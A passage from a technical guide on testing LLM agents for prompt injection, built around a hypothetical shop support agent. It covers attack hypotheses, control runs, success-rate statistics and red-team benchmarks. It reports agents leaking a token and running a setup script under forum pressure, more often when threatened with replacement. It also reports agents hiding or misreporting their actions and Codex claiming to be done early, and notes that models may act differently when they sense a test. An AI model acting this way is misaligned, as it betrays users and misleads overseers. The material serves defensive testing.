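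Hou and colleagues also used a language model to discard unlikely candidates before human review. In three runs on a subset of the projects, the ordinary analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time. The model then cut these to 74, 73 and 70, which included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. A reviewer who asks a model to read code should therefore expect its answers to vary between runs, and should keep the candidates it rejects.

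### Where this kind of reading stops

To refute an attack, an analysis must not miss any path, and to confirm one, it must not include paths that can't occur. Few programs meet both requirements. Agent Audit loses track of data that passes from one function to another, so a clean report from it can't rule out an attack. IAL-Scan tends to include too much, but it still missed seven loops that Hou and colleagues found by checking the alerts of two other methods.

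Agents make the problem worse because the model chooses the next tool while the system is running. In *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, Cai, Kim and Liu (2026) built a tool that analyses only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, which they say are still the most common kind. They left agents like OpenClaw, in which the model decides the order, to future research. The support agent's model also decides the order, and its reviewer can assume that the model might call the tools in any order. That assumption is right for ruling attacks out, but it produces a long list of attacks that may never happen.

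Even with a fixed order, the list can be long. Cai and colleagues studied applications including GPT-Researcher, which searches for information and writes reports. After an attack on it, static analysis found 1,895 calls that could have let in the malicious content. Ruling out irrelevant paths with the run's log still left 1,518.

Some code that looks dangerous never runs. Lv and colleagues checked Agent Audit's reports on Langflow, a program for building agents, and found that the reported weaknesses were harmless when the program ran. The analysis could not determine whether an attacker could reach them in the running program.

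Protections may also be outside the code. The support agent's fetch tool accepts any web address, but the shop's network might block all but a few sites. Someone who read only the code would then wrongly conclude that customer data could leave in a URL. IAL-Scan's six false alarms also came from overlooked limits, but those limits were in the software and hard to find.

The running system can also differ from the files the reviewer read. The shop might still be running last month's version, without a check added since. Or the setup file might request a narrow token that an administrator later widened by hand. Weissman's example was debugging code that someone forgot to remove before release. He wanted the system's documents and code frozen during the test. For the support agent, the reviewer should read the token's permissions from the live database and record which version of the code is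 running, because a confirmation by construction applies only to that version and those settings.

### Questions that no program can always answer

Even a complete and accurate description of a system doesn't guarantee an answer. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved this for a very general model of permissions.

The model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might act on, and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present, and can then add or delete rights or create and destroy rows and columns. For example, one command might let a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. The table is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't have it before.

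Harrison and colleagues showed that no algorithm can decide safety for every such system. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row in the table. Rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its current state. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that always decided safety could therefore determine whether any given machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

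Thirty years later, Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, corrected two errors elsewhere in the paper, but the main result stood. They also noted that "before" is ambiguous. Suppose an employee loses access to the refund queue in the evening and gets it back the next morning. Returning the right to its cell in the table is a leak if "before" means a moment earlier, but not if it means in the starting state. They showed that safety is undecidable under both readings.

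The theorem rules out a method that works for all systems, but a reviewer needs an answer for only one. Harrison and colleagues stressed that the question may still be decidable for particular systems and for restricted classes of systems. For instance, an algorithm exists if no command can create new rows or columns, although it may be too slow to use.

In the more practical *take-grant model*, by contrast, an algorithm can decide whether a right could spread to a given user. The model is a graph in which arrows between users, programs and files represent rights. If A has the "take" right over B, A can acquire any right that B has. If A has the "grant" right over B, A can give B any right that A has. Two further rules let a user or program create new objects and give up rights. The algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if there is no limit on how many objects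 can be created. *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, dates this kind of result to the same year as the undecidability proof. Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* likewise rejects as a myth the belief that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files, and gives an efficient algorithm for one well-known scheme of this type.

The support agent is simpler than any of these because none of its five tools changes a permission. The table stays fixed, so the reviewer can read the answer from it. This would no longer hold if the agent could start other agents and give them credentials.

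But a table that never changes doesn't make the agent safe. In H1, the agent reads the account for the stranger, who never gains the right to read it. Harrison and colleagues describe this as an "indirect" read, in which a user without access to a file reads it through a program that has access. They represent it with a command that adds the right to the user's cell and immediately deletes it, so that the temporary entry reveals the leak. For the support agent, the command would give a stranger a temporary right to read any account that the agent can read, and the table would immediately be unsafe.

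Whether that command belongs in the table depends on how much the reviewer trusts the model. Harrison and colleagues advise removing reliable users before testing for safety, since an owner who can give away access would otherwise make every system look unsafe. The reviewer can probably remove the shop's manager but has to keep the model, because strangers write part of its input.

### Refuting injection by design

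Some designs try to make the model's mistakes matter less, so that a reader can refute more hypotheses. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is a prominent example. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

1. One language model sees the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a plan as a short program. This model doesn't read untrusted content.
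2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted page or message, a second model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result as a variable, so text that misleads the second model can't give instructions to the first.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the labels and allows or denies the call.

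The first three steps resemble an earlier pattern by Willison, which protects the plan. The labels are there because an attacker might change the data in the plan, such as the address on an email, without changing the plan itself.

For H1, a policy could require that every recipient of an email be allowed to read everything in it. The invented phone number would be labeled as readable only by the test customer and the shop, so the interpreter would not send it to the stranger, whatever either model had produced.

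This refutation holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the labels are right and survive storage in the agent's notes, and the policies cover every tool that could do harm. The request also has to come from somebody the shop trusts, but in a support agent the obvious "user" is the person who sent the ticket. If the shop passed tickets to the planning model as trusted requests, an attacker could control the plan. The policies might still stop the email, but the separation between the two models would give no protection.

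The shop could instead write the trusted request itself, such as "handle this ticket under the returns policy", and treat the ticket as untrusted data. The plan would then need a branch for each kind of ticket. A stranger could still influence which branch runs and lie about a broken kettle to get a £40 refund. Using CaMeL wouldn't refute H4 either, unless a policy added up the refunds.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are also hard to verify by reading. CaMeL writes them in a restricted form of Python, which keeps features that make static analysis hard. For example, an error can change which step runs next, and so reveal something about private data without any value visibly passing between the steps. The paper concludes that these features prevent strong guarantees about where information flows, and points to FlowCaml, a language that enforces information-flow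 rules before a program runs. The shop therefore has to rely mostly on the interpreter's checks during each run, and the reviewer should concentrate on reading the interpreter and the policies.

### Is a missing control a finding?

Suppose the reviewer has shown that the lookup tool returns any account, but nobody has yet made the agent leak one. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether to report this.

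The best argument for waiting is that 20 of the 22 sensitive behaviours that Cui reproduced didn't qualify as vulnerabilities. Cui concludes that reproducing a behaviour isn't enough to establish a vulnerability without also considering the system's exposure, privileges and safeguards, and the likely impact. A missing control is even weaker evidence. Every system lacks many controls that somebody could recommend, and a shop that receives forty such findings may ignore the one that matters.

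On the other hand, Weissman wanted testers to find flaws without spending time exploiting them, and attackers won't wait for the shop to finish testing. Even if the model refuses today, the shop may replace it with a newer one next month. Adding a check to the lookup tool would probably take less time than measuring how often the current model can be fooled.

The disagreement is partly about whether the model's tendency to refuse counts as a control. If it does, the support agent isn't missing a control, but the shop is relying on one that sometimes fails and should know how often. Otherwise, nothing enforces the shop's rule against sharing a customer's details with anyone else. Not counting refusal as a control seems more sensible for account data, because the reviewer can't name any limit on how many records a stranger might get.

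A missing control is worth reporting if the reviewer can name the rule it leaves unenforced and has looked for protections elsewhere, including in the live settings. The report should list the missing control separately from the attack that relies on it. For the support agent, one entry would read "the lookup tool returns any customer's account to any session: confirmed by construction", and another "H1: not yet run". The shop could then repair the lookup tool immediately, and the testers could use the two hours set aside for H1 on something else.

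## What running the system can confirm

Somebody now has to send the support agent a ticket and see whether the invented phone number arrives in the sender's mailbox. It is easy to do this in a way that proves little, for example by testing last month's version of the agent or by taking its word for what it did. A run counts as evidence about the deployed agent if it meets five conditions:

- The attack arrives through the interface that the named attacker would use.
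- The agent has the configuration that the shop deploys.
- A verifier outside the agent decides whether the forbidden outcome occurred.
- The testers save a *trace*, which records everything that entered the model's input, every tool call and every result.
- The testers also make *control runs*, which are the same except that they leave out the attack.

The verifier confirms that the outcome occurred. The other four conditions help the testers work out why it occurred and whether it would also occur in the real shop.

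### The attacker's interface and the shop's settings

For H1, the interface is the ticket form. The ticket software may shorten a long message or strip its formatting, so text that works when a tester pastes it into the model's input could fail when submitted as a ticket.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving human testers the details of every defence in the system. This is reasonable, because a patient attacker might spend months learning those details, and testers don't have that long. But giving testers more *access* than the attacker has changes the hypothesis being tested. If the hypothesis is about what an attacker can do through a ticket, a tester who edits the agent's notes directly is not testing it.

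A large public competition shows how such choices affect the results. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on 464 people who tried to hijack agents built on 13 models, in 41 scenarios. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file. Participants could also read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to cause. Few real attackers would know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound on how often real attacks work. The bound covers only single-turn attacks, so a stranger who can reply to the support agent's emails might do better.

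The configuration includes the model's version, its standing instructions, the tools, the token's permissions and any filters. The competition's organisers switched off extended reasoning in most of the models, to be fair to those that lack it, so a shop whose agent uses extended reasoning can't assume the published rate for its model applies. The test copy should differ from the live shop only where it must, with invented customers and no connection to real payments.

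### Mailboxes, judges and the agent's own account

The best verifiers inspect the state of the system after the run. For H1, the verifier searches the mailbox for the phone number, and for H4, it adds up the refunds in the payment records. These checks can still miss things. If the agent spells the number out in words, a search for the digits won't find it, so the verifier should look for every form that a reader could turn back into the number.

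Another kind of verifier looks at tool calls. In the competition, a program checked whether the agent had made the harmful call named in the scenario. That works for comparing models, but it can mislead a shop. When the agent requests a £150 refund, the payment code holds the request until a person approves it, so the call alone doesn't prove that the refund was paid.

To succeed in most of the competition's scenarios, an attack also had to leave the user unaware of it. A database can't show whether the agent's final reply gave the attack away, so Dziemian and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It scored each reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7. They chose that threshold from experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both the program and the judge, seven used only the program and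 two used only the judge.

Under this rule, an attack that did the harm but left a clue in the reply usually counted as a failure. The shop should count such an attack as a success for H1, since the customer's details have still left the shop.

Nasr and colleagues found that model judges can be unreliable, because text that misleads one model may mislead another. The problem gets worse when a program searches for attacks and uses the judge's score as feedback. Text that fools the judge then scores as well as text that fools the agent, and the search may return whichever is easier to find. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

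The agent's own report is the weakest evidence. In 2026 the technology company AE Studio asked coding agents to repair a broken pricing service while keeping an access token secret. Twenty-four other agents on a forum had the solution, but they asked for the token first and told newcomers to run a setup script. According to TechRadar's *Study finds AI agents will share secrets if they get offered help*, AE Studio also looked at what the agents told their users afterwards.

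| What the agent did | Number of agents | Told the user unprompted | Admitted it when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave away the token | 43 | 8 | 43 |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 | 109 |

A tester who relied on unprompted reports would have missed more than four-fifths of the incidents of each kind. Direct questions uncovered far more, though the table doesn't show how many innocent agents would also have confessed. Agents can also claim to have done things they haven't. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

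### What a control run adds

AE Studio ran 181 trials with the swarm of agents on the forum. The coding agents leaked the token in 15% of them and ran the script in 24%. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

The control runs suggest that general carelessness with tokens accounts for only about two of the 15 percentage points. They can't show which feature of the swarm caused the difference, because the two forums probably differed in several ways. To find out, testers have to change one thing at a time, as AE Studio did when it told some agents that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of those agents, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of the agents that weren't threatened with replacement.

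TechRadar doesn't give the number of control runs, so it's unclear how strong their evidence is. If there were 50, then 2% means a single leak, and more than a third of such experiments would record no script runs even if agents ran the script 2% of the time on average.

For H1, a good control is a ticket from the same sender on the same subject, without the text meant to steer the agent. The test customer's record stays in the database, so the agent still has something to leak. The testers should alternate attack runs and control runs. If they ran all the controls the next day and the provider updated the model overnight, they could mistake the effect of the update for an effect of the ticket.

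### Six leaks in fifty runs

Suppose the testers send the same ticket to 50 fresh copies of the agent, and the phone number arrives in six of those runs and in none of 50 control runs.

The number exists only in the test customer's record, so even one arrival shows that the agent leaked it. The controls bear on whether the ticket's text was the cause. If the text made no difference, the six leaks could have fallen anywhere among the 100 runs, and the probability that all six would fall among the 50 attack runs is

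(50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46 × 45) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 × 95) ≈ 0.013.

That is small enough to confirm H1, provided the traces show that the details travelled by the path described in H1. If the number had also arrived in several control runs, the shop would have a worse problem than H1, because its agent would be leaking data to people who ask ordinary questions.

The measured rate is 6 ÷ 50 = 12%, but another 50 runs would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows the range. It comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. For small numbers of successes, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

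(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.12 and *n* = 50, the interval runs from about 6% to 24%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 3% to 21%. It also gives an interval of zero width when there are no successes, as if 50 failed attacks proved that the attack never works.

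The 50 runs must be new ones, separate from the tries used to pick the ticket. Testers usually try many tickets and keep the one that did best, and its success in those early tries is partly luck. If they try 20 tickets ten times each, and each ticket works 5% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one will succeed twice or more and seem to have a rate of 20% or higher.

### A rate of what?

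The 12% is the share of attempts with one ticket. Other ways of counting can give very different figures from the same data. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging and 8,648 succeeded. The attack success rate was therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models, so the rate was 100% when counted by model.

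The rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so a shop should not apply these figures to a newer model. With duplicates removed, each counted attempt on a given model and scenario used a different text. The rates therefore measure how often a participant's new text worked, while the shop's 12% measures how often the same ticket works when someone resends it.

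An average over several models may not describe any one of them. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from AE Studio's swarm in 50 trials, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for much of the leaking. A team that uses one of these models needs the figure for that model, because the 15% average would mislead it.

Testers also need a rule for runs that end early. According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither model got a complete score. If the shop's live agent sits behind the same filter, an attack the filter stops counts as a failed attack. If only the testers' account has the filter, the run doesn't show whether the attack would work on the live agent, and testers should repeat it without the filter.

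### No refunds in sixty runs

Suppose the testers try 60 times to cause a refund through a planted note, as H3 describes, and no refund appears.

The measured rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. To find the highest plausible rate, we look for the value of *p* at which 60 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049.

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 5%. This upper bound is approximately 3 ÷ *n*. By the same method, GPT-6.1-Sol's 50 refusals are compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

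A bound of 5% is not very reassuring. If the attack really worked 2% of the time, the testers would see no refunds in 60 runs with probability

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30.

An attacker who made 100 independent tries at the same rate would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So nearly a third of the time, the testers would find nothing wrong with an agent that a persistent stranger would probably defeat. The entry for H3 should read "not confirmed, 0 of 60 runs" and give the 5% bound.

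### Tries that differ from one another

The figure of 87% assumes that every try has the same 2% chance, whatever happened on the others. Some early government tests show how misleading that assumption can be. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published them in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich that simulates an agent's work in four settings, including a bank and an office. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024.

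The test used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts.

That is a large increase, but smaller than it would be if the attempts were independent. With an independent 57% chance of success each time, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The increase was probably smaller because the 57% is an average over attacks of very different strength. CAISI found that some tasks succeeded far more often than the average and others far less. Repeating an attack adds little if it nearly always works or almost never does.

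The support agent could have the same problem. Suppose an attacker has two tickets, one that works 4% of the time and one that never works. Their average success rate is 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries depends on how the attacker divides the tries between them.

| How the attacker uses 100 tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the tickets at random and keeps sending it | 49% |
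| Sends each ticket 50 times | 87% |
| Finds out which ticket works and sends only that one | 98% |

The testers should therefore record results for each ticket separately. CAISI recommends doing the same for each malicious task, since a low success rate for stealing files may matter more than a high success rate for sending a harmless email.

### Attackers who learn from failure

Real attackers usually read the reply to a failed ticket, guess what went wrong and write a better one, rather than sending the same ticket 100 times. Each try then depends on the ones before it, so the formula for independent tries can greatly underestimate the chance of success. Suppose an attacker's first ticket has a 1% chance of working, and each failure teaches them enough to raise the next ticket's chance by one percentage point. Their chance of succeeding within 20 tries is 90%, compared with 18% if every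 ticket had a 1% chance.

CAISI's tests showed how much adapting attacks to a model can matter. The strongest existing attack on the agent worked 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for that model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to measure them. The best of these worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the three settings not used to develop them. The 11% rate came from existing attacks and gave little indication of what a motivated person could do. The model is now old, but this lesson about method still holds.

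Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern with 12 published defences. In their search-based attack, a program repeatedly proposes attack texts, scores the results and varies the best ones. Two of the defences mark the trusted instructions or repeat them after the untrusted text. Against these, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority.

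These numbers come from a more powerful attacker than the shop is likely to meet. Nasr and colleagues allowed a great deal of computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it took. When they attacked filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score, which someone who sends tickets would never see. So the shop shouldn't expect nine malicious tickets in ten to succeed, but it also shouldn't trust a rate near zero from a fixed list of old attacks.

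Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but an agent that anyone can write to can also face hundreds of attackers.

The saved traces can help testers adapt their attacks faster. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) describes TrajRed, a program that measures how far an agent went along the attacker's intended path, even when the attack failed, and uses this to improve the next attempt. In AgentDojo's workplace-chat setting, TrajRed succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the best automatic baseline. For H1, a ticket that made the agent look up the wrong customer but not email the details is a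 better starting point for the next attempt than a ticket the agent ignored.

Some evidence points the other way. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so the participants as a group didn't seem to improve. However, they could switch freely between models and scenarios, and Dziemian and colleagues think that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Individuals could easily have improved without it showing in the total.

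The shop can adapt too. If it blocks an account after three suspicious tickets, the attacker needs a new account to continue. The testers should include this rule in the test. It would reduce the number of tries the attacker gets without making any one ticket less effective.

### Runs that wrongly confirm an attack

A test copy can be easier to attack than the shop. The testers may have given it a broader token or left out a check that the live lookup tool makes, so the agent leaks a record that the real one could not have reached. Even a well-known test suite can have such faults. CAISI's staff had to fix various bugs in AgentDojo's standard scenarios before using it. When an attack succeeds, testers can guard against this problem by rebuilding the copy from the deployed settings and repeating the attack there before they tell the shop to repair anything.

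The task testers give the agent can also lead it towards the attack. HeadTopics, a news aggregator, describes 49 separate runs in which AE Studio didn't mention the forum to the agents. Even so, 80% opened it and 59% signed up. Only three (6%) posted the token and five (10%) ran the script, compared with 15% and 24% in the main trials. The drop could be chance, since the interval for three leaks in 49 runs is 2% to 17%, which includes the main trials' 15%. It still makes sense to give the agent the instructions it has in deployment and let it come across the attack as it works.

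A faulty judge matters most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack works once in 200 runs, and the judge catches every success but also reports success in 2% of the failures. In 1,000 runs, the judge will report five real successes and about 20 false ones, so four out of five reports will be wrong. Control runs can expose this, because the judge will report successes there too. The testers should also check every reported success against the mailbox or the payment records.

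### Runs that wrongly clear the agent

An attack may fail because the attacker was weak. The testers can look for this by trying their tickets on a more vulnerable copy of the agent, but weak attacks can pass that check too. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model anyone can download, and failed on every closed model in the competition. It is better to give skilled people the traces and the details of the defences, and let them keep rewriting the tickets. Nasr and colleagues point out that even this kind of test cannot prove a defence robust.

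A weak *agent* can also look safe. Zhu and Yang warn that a low attack success rate may mean only that the agent is too incompetent to finish the attacker's task. If the support agent often fails to send email, it will leak very little until the shop switches to a better model. The testers should therefore measure how often the agent completes ordinary tickets in the same copy. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the same test suite, scores each model on both ordinary work and resistance to attack.

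Even a good attacker may find nothing in too few runs. The testers need about 300 runs without a success to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, by the 3 ÷ *n* rule. They would need about 2,800 to be equally confident that an attacker with 100 independent tries has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. Changing the code so that notes never pass between customers would probably take less work, and would also protect against tickets that nobody has thought of yet.

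If the code has to stay as it is, the testers can learn more from each run of H3 by splitting it. Suppose the traces show that the agent saved the false note in 12 of the 60 runs, or 20%. The testers could load one of those notes into 60 new sessions with other customers. If six of these ended in a refund, the second step would work 10% of the time, and the whole attack would work about

0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02,

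or 2% of the time. The 60 complete runs gave no hint of this. The estimate assumes that the chosen note was typical, so the testers still need one complete success to confirm H3, but they now have a good reason to keep trying.

Finally, the model might behave more carefully because something in its input suggests a test, such as a shop whose customers are called Test One and Test Two and whose orders all date from the same morning. The testers can fill the copy with realistic records, mix the attacks with ordinary tickets and read the traces for any remark about being tested. Even if they find none, the model could have noticed the test without mentioning it.

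The testers could also send the same ticket to a realistic copy of the shop and to an obviously artificial one. A large gap in leak rates would show that the setting matters, but a small experiment may not reveal the effect. With 50 runs of each, six leaks against two could easily be chance. The testers could also check the shop's live records for real tickets that steered the deployed agent. If they can't reproduce what one of those tickets did, their copy may differ from the shop in a way that matters, and they should look for that difference before relying on any of the copy's failed attacks.

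## How many suspected flaws survive testing

Weissman's team of four had time in six months to assess about 400 of its 1,000 flaw sheets, and could expect to confirm 50 to 100 of those on a weakly protected system. That is between one in eight and one in four of the sheets assessed, or one confirmed flaw for every one to two weeks of a person's work. The pace is demanding, because at Weissman's own rate of 10 to 20 sheets per person each month, 400 sheets would take 20 to 40 person-months, and the team had only 24.

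Testers confirmed most of the flaws in his count by reading. One of his five classes of confirmed flaw, "harmless", covers those that break the policy in a minor way or do no obvious damage. A team might prefer to leave such flaws out of its own count, but it should at least keep them on file, because the three flaws that together gave testers control of a whole machine were each harmless alone.

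The yield also depends on the system. The highest government ratings required a system to pass penetration testing with no flaws. Weissman said that even these systems had some flaws, though far fewer. If the support agent's testers confirm only one hypothesis in 20, the agent may be secure or the testers may be missing flaws, and the shop can't tell which from the yield alone.

### Finding a path and making it work

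Testers can fail to confirm a real flaw because nobody notices the path, or because somebody notices it but can't make the attack work. Liang and colleagues measured these failures separately for AgentXploit, their pair of auditing agents. They collected 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source agent projects from public reports dated 2023 to 2025. They kept a vulnerability only if it did concrete harm, ran in a test environment and had an outcome that a program could check.

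The analyser, which reads the code and writes the path records, keeps a queue of things to investigate. A new finding can add to the queue or change its order. The analyser saves its findings in a report outside the model's input, so a long search isn't limited by how much the model can hold at once.

The exploiter tries the paths on an isolated copy of the system, using only the interface an attacker would have, and revises each failed attempt based on the response. Only the verifier can declare success or read the target's protected data.

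| Test | What the agents receive | Average success over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyser alone | The code | 71.8% of paths recovered |
| Exploiter alone | A description of the flaw, and the running system | 88.0% of flaws exploited |
| Both together | The code and the running system | 59.3% of flaws found and exploited |

Codex, using the same underlying model, found and exploited 38.4%. Part of the gap came from stopping early. In 92 of its 216 runs, Codex reported that it was finished when it hadn't succeeded, and in 88 of those it had budget left. Liang and colleagues then gave it the same limit as AgentXploit and told it to keep going, which raised its score to 46.3%. But it still used only about 76,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, compared with AgentXploit's 108,000. Some of the remaining 13-point gap may therefore come from AgentXploit's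 higher token use, so the experiment can't show how much the division into two agents contributed.

In the one run that the researchers examined for causes, AgentXploit failed on 29 of the 72 flaws. The analyser missed the path in 20 cases, and the exploiter failed in the other nine. The exploiter therefore succeeded on 43 of the 52 paths that the analyser found, or 83%. Missed paths caused most of the failures, which is a good reason to spend time on the list of access paths before anyone writes an attack. The 83% is weaker evidence of how often a plausible path in an ordinary system will prove real, because the researchers had already shown that every flaw in the set was exploitable.

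The success rate also varies widely between projects. The GPT_Academic project supplied 22 of the 72 flaws, and in the same run AgentXploit succeeded on 19 of those but only 24 of the other 50 (48%). A team auditing its own unfamiliar code might do better to expect a rate near 48% than the overall 59%.

Only 13 of the flaws had indirect paths, like those that reach the support agent through web pages or notes, so one flaw changes that group's rate by 7.7 percentage points. When given a description of each flaw, the exploiter succeeded on 71.8% of these flaws, but in the run that the researchers examined, it exploited all eight of the indirect paths that the analyser had found. Perhaps the indirect paths that are easiest to find are also the easiest to exploit, though eight cases are too few to establish that.

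### How long to keep trying

Liang and colleagues also ran the exploiter on AgentDojo, the test suite that CAISI used. AgentDojo specifies where the attacker can put text, so the exploiter did not have to search for a path and only had to write the attack. It succeeded on 48.0% of the 629 task combinations at the start and on 79.2% after 50 rounds of revision. The opening attack therefore failed on nearly 200 combinations where a revised attack later succeeded. Testers who tried only once would have recorded all of these as "not confirmed".

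The researchers then removed parts of the exploiter to see what had helped. Without the target's responses and traces, it reached 69.1%. When they replaced its own collection of starting attacks with one from other studies, it reached only 49.6%. The starting attacks mattered more than the feedback, at least against GPT-4.1, the older model that ran the agent under attack. For the support agent's testers, this suggests starting with attacks that suit a shop's ordinary work, then using the traces to revise them.

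### Candidates that turn out to be false

AgentXploit's recovery rate measures how many known flaws it found, but not how many false leads it reported. The *precision* of a list of candidates is the share that are real. To estimate it, Liang and colleagues checked by hand all five candidates the analyser reported for OpenHands, another coding agent. Two were valid and within the benchmark's scope, one was a real security problem outside that scope, and two were false.

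The precision was therefore 40%, or 60% if the out-of-scope problem counts. It should count for a shop, which wants to know about any real flaw, whether or not a benchmark covers it. But with only five candidates, the 95% interval around 60% runs from 23% to 88%, and the researchers warn against applying the result to the other projects.

Precision largely determines how much testing time each confirmed flaw takes. If each candidate takes two hours to test, a precision of 60% means about 3.3 hours of testing for each real flaw. At 23%, it would be 8.7 hours, most of it spent on candidates that turn out not to be flaws. The shop should therefore record every candidate it rejects, since a report that lists only the successes leaves that time out.

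A benchmark can also count a real vulnerability as a false alarm. AgentXploit reported eight additional vulnerabilities, in four of the projects, that matched none of the 72 targets. They did not count toward its score in the main results, and a stricter scorer might have treated them as false alarms.

### Forty-four flaws from seventy paths

Lv and colleagues ran their main test of AgentLens, the program that ranks paths by severity and length, on five popular open-source coding agents, with no list of targets. AgentLens builds a graph of each agent, linking two components wherever one calls the other or passes data to it. It uses public vulnerability databases and a scan by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to mark the components that may be weak. It drops any path contained in a longer one and keeps one path from each group with the same entry point, operation and weaknesses.

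A language model then writes an attack for each remaining path and places it in a realistic conversation of up to five turns. The program runs the conversation and checks for a violation using conditions the researchers set beforehand. Security experts then review the result.

| Agent | Components marked as weak | Paths tested | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 60 | 19 | 8 |
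| MetaGPT | 83 | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 303 | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 58 | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 31 | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 535 | 70 | 44 |

The 44 vulnerabilities are 63% of the paths, compared with the 12% to 25% that Weissman's teams confirmed. These rates aren't directly comparable, because AgentLens had discarded most of its suspicions before the count began. The same 44 are only 8% of the 535 marked components. Any team can raise its survival rate by writing down only the hypotheses it already believes, so it should report the stage at which it started counting.

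The number of marked components also poorly predicted the number of flaws. Goose had almost ten times as many marked components as Roo-Code, but only one more path and two more vulnerabilities.

The other 26 paths remain uncertain because some may be impossible and others may only have needed a better attack. When Lv and colleagues wrote new attacks for Aider five times from the same graph, they confirmed seven or eight vulnerabilities each time, so the attacks' wording seems to have made little difference. But they didn't redraw the graph, and the scan for weaknesses also relies on a language model, so the results might vary more if the whole process were repeated.

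In a test of how much it misses, AgentLens found 15 of the 20 known vulnerabilities in a version of OpenClaw, a detection rate of 75% (95% interval 53% to 89%). The underlying model alone found none in one attempt and two in each of two others, which makes it less likely that AgentLens succeeded because the model had memorized public reports. AgentLens produced no false positives, but this is less impressive than it sounds because it reports a vulnerability only after an attack has worked.

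A successful test can also confirm a flaw without showing that an attacker could exploit it alone. In one confirmed attack on Aider, a project's README file gave the address of an internal service that holds information about a cloud computer. Aider fetched the address because its code never checks whether a destination is internal. That missing check is a flaw, but the test conversation also included a request from the user to fetch the address, and Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches anything. An attacker who controlled only the README would have needed the user's help. Similarly, if a tester of the support agent wrote both the stranger's ticket and the shop's own instructions, a successful attack would confirm that a check is missing, but not that a stranger could exploit it with the ticket alone.

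### Do findings from reading fail when tested?

Lv and colleagues hold that findings from reading need to be tested. To support this, they compared AgentLens with Agent Audit and AgentFuzz, checking all three programs' findings by hand. AgentFuzz sends test messages to an agent to try to push data into dangerous operations.

| Agent tested | AgentFuzz | Agent Audit | AgentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
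| Langflow | 3 | 0 | 11 |
| Aider | 0 | 3 | 8 |

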